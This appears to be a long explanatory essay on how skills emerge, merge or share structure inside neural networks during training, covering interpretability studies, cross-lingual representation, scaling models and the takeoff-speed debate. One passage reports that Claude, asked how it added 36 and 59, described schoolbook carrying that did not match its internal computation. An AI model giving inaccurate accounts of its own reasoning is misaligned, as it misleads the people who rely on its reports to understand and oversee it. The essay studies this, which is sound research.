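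A transformer has many attention heads, small units that each draw information from particular earlier words. The researchers took a prompt that the later checkpoint could complete and the earlier one could not, and recorded every head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Finally, they replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the most helpful heads together.

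To repeat a string, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous character and one that attended to the character to be copied. Replacing more heads recovered more of the ability, so the "missing component" was a set of complementary attention patterns spread over several heads.

The same procedure worked on three other tasks: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and identifying the recipient of an action. In a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In the example the researchers studied, one attention head focused heavily on "John" in the earlier checkpoint, and most of that attention had moved to "Mary" in the later checkpoint.

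These transplants show that the rest of the earlier model could already use the right pattern. But the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they then tested, so some of the recovery is due to that selection. In the largest model, which has 410 million weights, the sets of heads chosen for different string-copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets. This suggests that the choice of heads was only partly specific to each prompt. The models were small and the tasks elementary, and the researchers leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

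They also built tasks in which they knew the right pattern in advance. In one, the input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss fell in a series of sudden drops. During one drop they examined closely, two attention heads together learned which three input bits mattered for one output bit.

It makes sense that such learning is abrupt, because knowing two of the three bits gives no clue to whether the total is odd or even. A network that has found only two of them therefore answers no better than before. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right bits, the plateaus disappeared. In another task with longer inputs, a network made no progress in 10,000 steps without such a nudge, but left the plateau after about 100 steps with one. The networks struggled to find the relevant parts of the input, but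 easily learned the calculation that followed.

Training on other data can teach a model part of a skill it lacks. In four runs, a model with 160 million weights that was first trained on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier once it moved on to ordinary text. It did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. Training on several tasks together may have shortened plateaus for a similar reason in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, though they did not identify what the tasks had in common.

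Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, tracked several components as they developed in one network. They gave a four-layer transformer lists of facts such as "ab = c", with letters standing for elements of a mathematical group. The letters changed meaning from one list to the next, so the network could not memorize what "a" meant and had to work it out from the other facts. For instance, it could answer "ba =" with c by finding "ab = c" and assuming that order didn't matter. If the list contained "db = b", it could infer that d changes nothing and answer "da =" with a. It could also rule out answers, because in a group ab and ac differ whenever b and c do.

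| Order | What the network learned | How it appeared in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the equals signs and commas go | Sharp drop in loss |
| 2 | Which letters belong to the same group, and that one of the two letters in the question may be the answer | Soon afterwards |
| 3 | Copying an answer from earlier in the list, then copying from a fact with its letters swapped | Sharp drop in loss |
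| 4 | Spotting the element that changes nothing, and ruling out impossible answers | More gradually, and together |
| 5 | Combining several facts to derive a new one | Last, and only partly (about 60% correct) |

So the stages in the loss matched separate skills. The fourth stage is the most useful for understanding mergers. To answer "da =", the network raised the scores of both d and a, then lowered the score of d because d changes nothing. It learned to raise both scores early on, which got it to about 50% on such questions, as expected when choosing between two candidates. To do better, it also had to lower the score of d. It learned to do this gradually, which shows that a missing component can hold back an ability without causing a jump when it arrives.

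(How gradual this was depends on the measure. Todd and colleagues also describe an abrupt rise in accuracy on the broader set of questions that the network could not answer by copying.)

The attention head that copied answers also lowered the score of the identity element. Todd and colleagues suspect that this second function has something in common with ruling out impossible answers, which would explain why the two skills improved together. If they are right, a single new component can raise several skills at once, and an outside observer could easily mistake that for a merger. Testing the checkpoint before the gain would show which had happened, because a network about to merge its skills can already do each task, while one that lacks a component does the tasks badly or not at all.

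### Chance

Two models trained on the same data in the same way can differ greatly because of the random seed, which sets their starting weights. The timing of a jump varies especially widely. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the slowest networks to grok took about six times as long as the fastest, and in Manir and Rupa's they took about ten times as long. In Baherwani and colleagues' runs, the models that never learned to repeat a string were all from the three smallest sizes.

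Such variation can make a skill seem to appear at a particular model size when researchers compare only one run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks at every size they tested to add long numbers, and 250 at every size on a counting task. Each network tended to do either well or badly, even among those of the same size. On the counting task, performance rose in a nearly straight line with size across the runs that shared one seed, but jumped abruptly across the runs that shared another. This variation cannot cause a jump within a single run, which still requires a change in the network.

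They found similar splits in a language model. Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on different mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25% accuracy.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy over 80 runs |
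|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

A score near zero meant that the model was not giving valid multiple-choice answers. So chance determined which of the middle runs acquired the missing component, the answer format. A version with three times as many weights learned the format in every run with the 10% mixture.

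Chance can also decide which general rule a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on a sentence like "The dog that can swim does bark", where the wrong rule moves "can". With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer networks scored around 70% on such cases, with no clear split between runs. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

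Training more models with different random seeds can test whether a sudden gain is due to chance variation between runs, but this takes many runs, and nobody trains a frontier model even ten times for this purpose. If a skill fails to appear in one run, its true success rate at that model size could be almost anything. Even if it fails to appear in ten runs out of ten, the success rate could still be about one in four, since that rate would produce ten failures in a row around 5% of the time.

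Variation in when skills appear undermines any argument that a jump in capability between two released models means the larger one must have reorganised itself. It is not evidence against mergers, because a network might merge its skills at an unpredictable time. The order in which skills appear may be more predictable than their timing. In Todd and colleagues' networks, the stages occurred in the same order across seeds.

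Several of these causes can act at once. For example, a model might acquire a missing component at a random time, and strict scoring might exaggerate the effect. The table lists what each cause would look like by itself.

| Cause | Score with partial credit | Before the gain | Inside the model after the gain | Repeat runs at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Rises gradually | Most steps are already right | Same methods as before | Similar curves |
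| Chained skills | Single skills can rise gradually while chains jump | Each skill usually works alone | Damage to one skill harms only that skill and chains that use it | Can vary if learning depends on a few lucky successes |
| Missing component | Can still jump | Tasks fail, but adding the component makes them work | Damage to the component harms every task that needs it | The gain comes at different dates |
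| Chance | Can still jump between models | Other runs of the same size may already have the skill | Successful and failed runs of one size differ | The share of successful runs rises gradually with size |
| Merger | Jumps only if the takeover itself improves answers quickly | Each skill works through its own circuit | One circuit serves all the skills, and the old ones are gone or unused | Dates could vary here too |

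## How far large language models share structure across skills

Trained language models contain a good deal of structure that several skills share. It is harder to show that this shared structure replaced separate structures for each skill, or that any ability improved suddenly when it did. Languages are a convenient test case because researchers can ask a model the same question in English, French and Chinese and check whether it uses the same method in each.

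### How researchers find the parts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to approximate the neurons' outputs using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They labelled each feature by reading the passages that activated it. For example, one feature is active on Texas, and another on sums that come to about 92.

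For a given prompt, the researchers trace which features raise or lower the activation of others on the way to the answer. The resulting diagram describes an imitation of the model, so they test it on the model itself. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram shows Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

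The method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also takes the attention patterns as given. The published cases are ones that worked, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

### One opposite in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for "opposite" and for smallness led to features for largeness, while other features represented the language and determined the word. The researchers could change each part separately. When they put in "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in French and Chinese too. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, again from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Replacing the language features changed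 only the language of the answer.

An edit made through one language therefore changes the others to match, as expected if they share a circuit. To make the edits work, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength. The sharing was partial. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten mattered enough to appear in all three trimmed diagrams. English works as a kind of default, because the shared features promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

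The researchers measured how many features Claude shares across languages by running paragraphs and their translations through it. They divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. If 300 features were active on an English paragraph, 300 on its French translation and 200 on both, the overlap would be 200 out of 400, or 50%. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French.

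That comparison involves only two models, and each needs its own set of features, so part of the difference could come from the measuring tool. A better-matched comparison gives a similar result. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) takes a model's representation of a word, finds the five most similar representations, and counts how many come from other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the open multilingual model BLOOM scored 0.25 with 560 million weights and 0.40 with 7.1 billion. Both versions were trained on the same collection of text.

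The model with more capacity shared more structure across skills, which doesn't fit well with the idea that scarce capacity drives merging. Larger models may learn more from the same amount of training.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports circuits shared across languages even in models trained without a dominant language, so the sharing does not come only from converting everything into English.

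Holmström and colleagues trained 21 models further on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested them in other languages. Models that shared more structure tended to do better. Their rankings by sharing and by test performance had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the link held after the researchers allowed for model size. But because the study compared finished models, it cannot show whether the ability rose when the sharing did.

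### When the sharing arrives

If a merger caused a sudden gain, test scores should jump at the checkpoints where a shared structure replaces separate ones. Researchers have seen shared structures replace language-specific ones in open models, but they have not found an accompanying jump in ability.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed the smallest BLOOM model through training. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they ranked the model's neurons in each language by how reliably their activity predicted that a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, the rankings for different languages had little in common. By step 400,000, about one sixth of the top 500 neurons were the same for any two languages. With roughly 100,000 neurons in the model, chance would produce an overlap of about half a percent.

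They then kept the neurons they had found with Spanish text highly active and let the model write freely. At step 10,000, activating the earthquake neurons made it write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. A representation specific to Spanish had become shared across several languages, which is close to a merger of representations in a real language model. But representing "earthquake" is only one part of a skill, and the researchers chose to study the model's internals without testing whether it got better at any task.

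The pace of the change is hard to judge. Holmström and colleagues report a jump in sharing between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion weights, but those checkpoints are 90,000 steps apart, so the increase could have been sudden or gradual. They report no such jump in the 560-million-weight model, which Riemenschneider and Frank also studied. The two teams measured different things, which may explain why they disagree about this smaller model. Riemenschneider and Frank also trained their own small model, with a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, and they describe the overall process as gradual.

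In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) directly compared shared structure with ability at grammatical agreement, such as preferring "the women are" to "the women is", in a BLOOM model with about a billion weights. They built one set of features across several training checkpoints so they could follow each feature over time, and estimated how much each one contributed to correct answers.

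Accuracy had jumped by the time the model had been trained on 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it levelled off by 55 billion. At 6 billion, many important features still worked in only one language. For instance, a detector for the main verb of a sentence responded only to English. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese then dipped slightly. By 341 billion tokens it was much higher than at 55 billion, although accuracy had hardly changed in between.

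| Tokens read | Agreement accuracy | Important features shared between languages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | Has just jumped | A moderate number |
| 55 billion | Has levelled off | Slightly fewer for four European languages |
| 341 billion | About the same | Many more, especially for languages in Latin script |

The sudden gain in accuracy came before most of the sharing between languages, so this model evidently did not need the later, fuller sharing to make that gain. The later sharing might still have helped in ways the test could not easily show, because the model was already passing it. Bayazit and colleagues also looked at only one layer, and at only the ten most important features for each language and type of agreement. Hindi never shared features to the same extent, and most of those it did share detected punctuation and brackets.

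With more closely spaced checkpoints, the separate stage looks short or even absent. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a European model with 1.7 billion weights. They recorded the model's activity as it translated a word such as "mill" between several pairs of languages, then averaged the recordings. They put this average into the model while it was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the average carries the idea of a mill independently of language, the model should write *moulin*, the French for "mill".

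This worked from early in training, generally about as well as an ordinary request to translate "mill". The researchers conclude that separate concepts for each language did not clearly come before shared ones. If they are right, there were few separate concepts for a merger to replace.

BLOOM and EuroLLM may differ less than they seem to. If EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints were evenly spaced over its 4 trillion training tokens, they would be about 150 billion tokens apart. A stage when languages are still represented separately, like the one at 6 billion tokens in BLOOM, would then be over before the first checkpoint. EuroLLM also trained on translated texts throughout, which may have led it to share structure across languages sooner.

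Translation kept improving after the shared concepts had formed. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a multilingual model that first mostly copies words and later learns to translate them. In EuroLLM, translation into and out of the less common languages improved most in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts translated directly among many languages. The shared concepts had formed much earlier, so the late gain probably came from connecting more languages to them. Körner and colleagues also warn that some apparent gains are changes in behaviour. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and a model can score higher just by switching to the sense that the test expects.

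### Identical languages that stay apart

The strongest evidence against automatic merging comes from an experiment in which separate solutions would be redundant. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, made two copies of English that were identical except that they shared no tokens. A model that mapped one copy onto the other would have to learn English only once.

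To see whether it did, the researchers added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared a set number of times in each language, up to 1,000. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B)

The score is β_B divided by β_A. If each appearance in A added 0.05 points to accuracy and each appearance in B added 0.01, the score would be 20%, so five appearances in B would raise accuracy as much as one in A.

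| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic, model with 7 billion weights | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English, model with 7 billion weights | −1.5% |
| Two copies, with 20% of each pair of matching tokens' representations tied together | 8.6% |
| Two copies, with 50% tied together | 82.7% |
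| Two copies, with matching tokens identical at the start but free to change | 78.6% |

The negative scores are noise around zero. The model learned English separately for each set of tokens. The two sets ended up with similar layouts, and a simple transformation could largely align them, but the model had not aligned them itself. Even when matching tokens started in the same place, training moved them somewhat apart.

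The jump from 8.6% to 82.7% is a sharp threshold, but in an unusual variable, the share of each token's representation that the researchers tied together. Like the task diversity threshold, it comes from comparing separate models.

A practical remedy supports the same explanation. The researchers used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, keeping the Arabic grammar and word order. This raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary so that the English words had the wrong meanings, the score was only 3.0%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the two languages sharing tokens with the same meaning.

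Claude can use common features for "small" and *petit* even though these models cannot carry a fact between two copies of English, because a model could use one circuit for finding opposites and still store facts about an obscure company separately in each language. Everyday training text also links languages through names, numbers and mixed-language passages, and the two copies of English had no such links.

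Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, isolated one obstacle to connections between skills. They trained small transformers to add modulo 113 in two "languages" with no symbols in common. The networks put the answers in both languages into nearly the same few dimensions. Yet the representations of corresponding numbers had almost no similarity (0.015, where 1 means they point in the same direction).

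This is because sums alone do not determine which foreign number is which. With a modulus of 7, for example, doubling every number keeps all the sums true, so 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 6 = 3. Training a network only on sums therefore cannot establish whether a foreign symbol means 2 or 4. Modulo 113, there are 12,656 ways to rename the numbers and keep every sum true.

A task that depends on the order of the numbers removes the ambiguity. For example, "the larger of 3 and 4 is 4" becomes "the larger of 6 and 1 is 1" after doubling, which is false. When the networks also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843. Adding a second copy of the addition task would not reduce the ambiguity, because it repeats the same information. Subtraction fixes only the position of zero, since any number minus itself is zero. Training on subtraction brought the two languages' zeros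 together but left most other numbers apart. A property learned in one language carried over better to the other when the answers matched more closely.

Two skills can therefore use the same part of a network without either helping the other. A clear correspondence is necessary but not sufficient. English surely has enough structure to identify each of its words, but Gaber and colleagues' models still failed to connect the copies.

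### Patchwork that many tasks use

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer, a little over 90. Another set uses a memorised table of single-digit sums to work out that the answer ends in 5, since 6 + 9 does. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools, which is not what the features were doing.

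Claude uses several heuristics in place of one rule, which partly fits the hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues that a network's knowledge of a single concept is fractured among disconnected mechanisms. But Claude's heuristics are connected, and it uses the same ones for tasks that look unrelated.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in academic references. In one text, Claude predicts 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

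Citing a journal does not look like arithmetic, and an arithmetic test would not reveal that the model uses addition for both. The skills still have separate parts. Before it can add, the model has to recognise that a reference calls for addition and retrieve the year in which the journal began. As with the adder that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, several skills share a component without having merged completely.

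So a method can be fragmented inside and still serve many tasks. Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis is more about whether a method is fragmented than about how many tasks it serves, and their test with pencils and chickens cannot distinguish between the two.

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2026) describe parallel mechanisms, in which a model reaches an answer by several routes at once. For the question about Dallas, for example, Lindsey and colleagues found both the route through Texas and a shortcut, similar to rote recall, that leads straight from Dallas to Austin.

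A merger is harder to establish when a network has several routes to the same answer. A general method could develop alongside Freeborn's patchworks and contribute to the answers without replacing them. Accuracy might then rise gradually as the new method gained strength. Disabling the new method might also do little damage, because the old ones would still work, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

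### Neurons with one job

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the assumption that neurons are too muddled to study directly. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published estimates for the open model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function and roughly another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the chosen thresholds.

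Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

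Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and can be described briefly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with one common kind of learned feature. If these results hold up, researchers will be able to follow circuits through training without first building a second network to imitate the model.

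But a model's neurons can be clean, with one clear job each, whether or not its skills share structure. Even entries in a memorised table can be clean. For example, one model might have a single neuron for all sums ending in 5, while another has separate neurons for such sums about pencils, chickens and months. Both models have clean neurons, but only the first has a common method, and researchers have to trace the connections between neurons to discover this.

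Shared neurons don't prove that a model uses the same method for two tasks either. The "John" neuron helps with two facts, but the model may retrieve them differently. What counts as one job is also partly a choice. Cammarata's example is similar idioms in two languages, which could count as one job or two. An account of mergers needs to explain whether the model processes them as one.

Larger models are not always more unified. In Cammarata's image networks, a single neuron in a network with little capacity might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. In BLOOM, however, greater capacity came with more sharing between languages. Extra capacity may do both, separating things that differ while joining things that mean the same.

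### Proofs that join distant fields

If models share more structure between subjects than people do, they might connect fields that specialists keep apart. OpenAI announced what looks like an example in May 2026. One of its models had used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a problem in discrete geometry that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is chosen well. If the unit is √65 times the grid spacing, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². This makes about eight pairs per point. A unit of √5 times the spacing would give only about four, because 5 is a sum of two squares in just one way, 1² + 2².

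Larger grids allow better choices, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI's model found some that do by replacing the grid with arrangements built from richer number systems.

The two fields already had some connection, since Erdős's own grid relies on sums of two squares, a classic topic in number theory. The model took that connection much further than anyone had expected.

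The mathematician Daniel Litt thinks that models still build little new theory. The unit distance result fits this view, because it applies deep existing tools to an old question. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy goes further and argues that models cannot make conceptual leaps. That is harder to maintain after the local smoothing proof of October 2026, which relied on a newly invented equation for waves. The proof is easier to reconcile with Litt's more modest view, since an auxiliary equation is not a new theory.

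Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same habit in more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the results suggest that a model can know a great deal about many fields without routinely combining that knowledge in new ways.

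None of this can show whether skills have merged inside a model, because writing a proof does not change the weights. While working on a problem, a model can write down a fact about number fields, read it back, and apply it to points in a plane. It can combine the two subjects this way even if it handles them with entirely separate circuits. That would be composition, and a long argument provides many opportunities for it.

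An earlier merger might have made the connection easier to find. To show that, researchers would need to run the damage and editing tests described above on geometry and number theory, using checkpoints from before and after the supposed merger.

The critics' evidence is no better suited to the question. A model could have merged dozens of methods during training and still return to familiar ideas, because merging methods reorganises what the model can already do and need not lead it to try less familiar ones.

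## Whether a merger would show in the progress of whole models

A model could merge dozens of its methods without visibly changing its overall score. Suppose a merger lifts accuracy from 10% to 90% on every test question it affects. A merger that affects 2% of the questions would raise the overall score by 1.6 points, and one that affects 40% would raise it by 32. The last column of the table shows how long models improving by 20 points a year would take to gain as much.

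| Share of questions affected | Rise in the total score | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 points | 1 month |
| 10% | 8 points | 5 months |
| 40% | 32 points | 19 months |

A score on a 500-question test can easily shift by two points depending on which questions happen to be included, so nobody would notice the smallest of these mergers. The largest would be obvious, but even that gain is smaller than the gain from two years of progress.

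Whether mergers show in the total depends as much on their timing as on how many questions they affect. Twenty mergers that each affect a different 2% of the questions would raise the total by 32 points if they all happened in the same month. If they happened one a month, they would raise it by about 19 points a year, which is almost exactly the ordinary trend. A smooth trend is therefore no evidence against mergers, since mergers alone could produce it.

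The same merger can also be broad on one measure and narrow on another. A new shared method for algebra might affect 40% of a mathematics exam but only 1% of the words in ordinary text. If the loss on those words fell from 2 to 1, the average loss over all the text would fall by 0.01.

### Many small steps in one smooth curve

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though some individual abilities arrive abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that the k-th quantum helps with is

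p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the avoidable loss that remains after n quanta is proportional to the combined share of all the quanta still missing, which is roughly n^−α. If each quantum also takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss falls along the kind of curve that researchers observe.

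Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to match these assumptions. It had 500 subtasks. In each one, the model had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly.

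In this model, large improvements can only come early. A subtask that accounts for 35% of predictions also gets 35% of the practice, so the network learns it long before the rare ones. By the hundredth subtask, each improvement is too small to see. A broad merger late in training would break this pattern, as if the network had learned the most common subtask after the hundredth.

That could happen if a widely useful method were unusually hard to find, or if a network could learn it only after acquiring many other skills. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, but they name this as a limitation and suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. They also accept that scaling might change what a network has learned as well as add to it. Their equations only add quanta, so they cannot represent a merger, which replaces several quanta with one.

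*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that skills are learned independently. It compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which one skill begins to develop as another finishes. The quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps, and the Domino model seems to come closer to published results. But this kind of dependence changes only the timing of each gain and doesn't make any gain broad.

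The evidence from language models is less clear than that from the invented dataset. In six of the Pythia models, each doubling in size cut the average loss by about 6%, but a seventh, larger model did not fit this trend. When Michaud and colleagues looked at predictions of single words, the loss on some dropped at a single model size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes. Several quanta per word would explain this, but as they point out, so would gradual learning with no quanta. Because each size had only one training run, even the sharp drops may be noise.

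The quantization model gives good reason not to infer smooth learning from a smooth curve, but much less reason to expect the next step to be small. It assumes that models learn the most widely useful skills first, and a merger that came late and had broad effects would violate that order.

### The argument over abrupt progress

Most people who have argued for a sudden leap in AI had a research discovery in mind, not a change inside one network during training, but their arguments carry over fairly well. According to the "secret sauce" argument, intelligence depends on one or a few simple insights, and systems that lack them are a poor guide to systems that have them. A merger of many skills into one general method would be a secret sauce that arose through training instead of research. According to the "missing gear" argument, nearly all the parts are already in place, but the system won't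 work until the last one is added. Adding that part, which could be something like the missing attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues transplanted, would produce a leap without any merger.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and it will already transform the world. The essay therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year.

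Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt change, replied in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that there will be precursors, but that their effects need not be proportionate. He argued that a system with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but the prototypes didn't fly 80% slower. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in Go.

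Yudkowsky's main example is that chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees haven't come close. He infers that a small change to a design can make it far more general, and that there are "ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once". A merger of skills broad enough to show in measures of a whole model would be one of those ways.

Christiano explains the same example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering. A trait that nothing selects for can change very quickly while the selected traits change slowly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because we cannot infer the shape of engineering's progress curve from the fact that engineering differs from evolution.

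I think Christiano's account explains the past better than the other one, but it is only partly reassuring about mergers.

Training lowers the loss, and developers watch a limited set of test scores, so the loss and those scores should improve steadily. Like engineering among apes, an ability that nobody tests is not directly selected for, so it could improve suddenly.

Yudkowsky also accepts that current networks get much of their breadth from many shallow patterns, and that this route to useful AI may have more intermediate stages. The partial sharing in Llama and Claude looks more like this route than the discovery of a single core.

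In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a leap and found none convincing. Katja Grace, who began collecting them, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that the debate had rarely changed anyone's mind and that a written list might help. Grace added that the list was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed.

AI Impacts is not convinced that AI progress could jump because intelligence is one simple algorithm, since people have invented many simple things and few of them caused a discontinuity. To change its view, it would want a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. It considers two versions of the argument. In one, nobody has found the algorithm yet, and in the other, deep learning is already the algorithm and only needs more hardware. Mergers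 suggest another possibility, that researchers may have a training method that finds the algorithm only after a network has learned a great deal else.

The historical record supports this reply less than it once did. In 2018 AI Impacts called the base rate of such jumps "extremely low". It had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and it considered only one of the technologies involved, nuclear weapons, arguably very important. Its broader study later found jumps of that size in more than half of the trends it examined. Even allowing for the fact that those trends were hand-picked, "extremely low" now seems too strong.

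Another of its replies applies poorly to mergers. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so value for money would hardly jump even if bullet speed did. This argument assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. A developer who doesn't know that a merger is coming can't spend extra to reach it, and would get the gain for the ordinary cost of a training run.

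### Which recent gains broke their trend

Two measures dominate the current debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. The other measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

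Both sped up in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April of that year and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI found, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. (Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning.)

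A fuller analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures had accelerated: ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted these three best overall. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper, and there was a one-off jump between the two lines. Epoch AI could not separate the causes, because reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computation at the time of answering all arrived within a few months.

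The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. If reasoning models had improved because of one new method that worked on every kind of problem, they should have shown some of that gain on WeirdML too. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions. The evidence is limited, since WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

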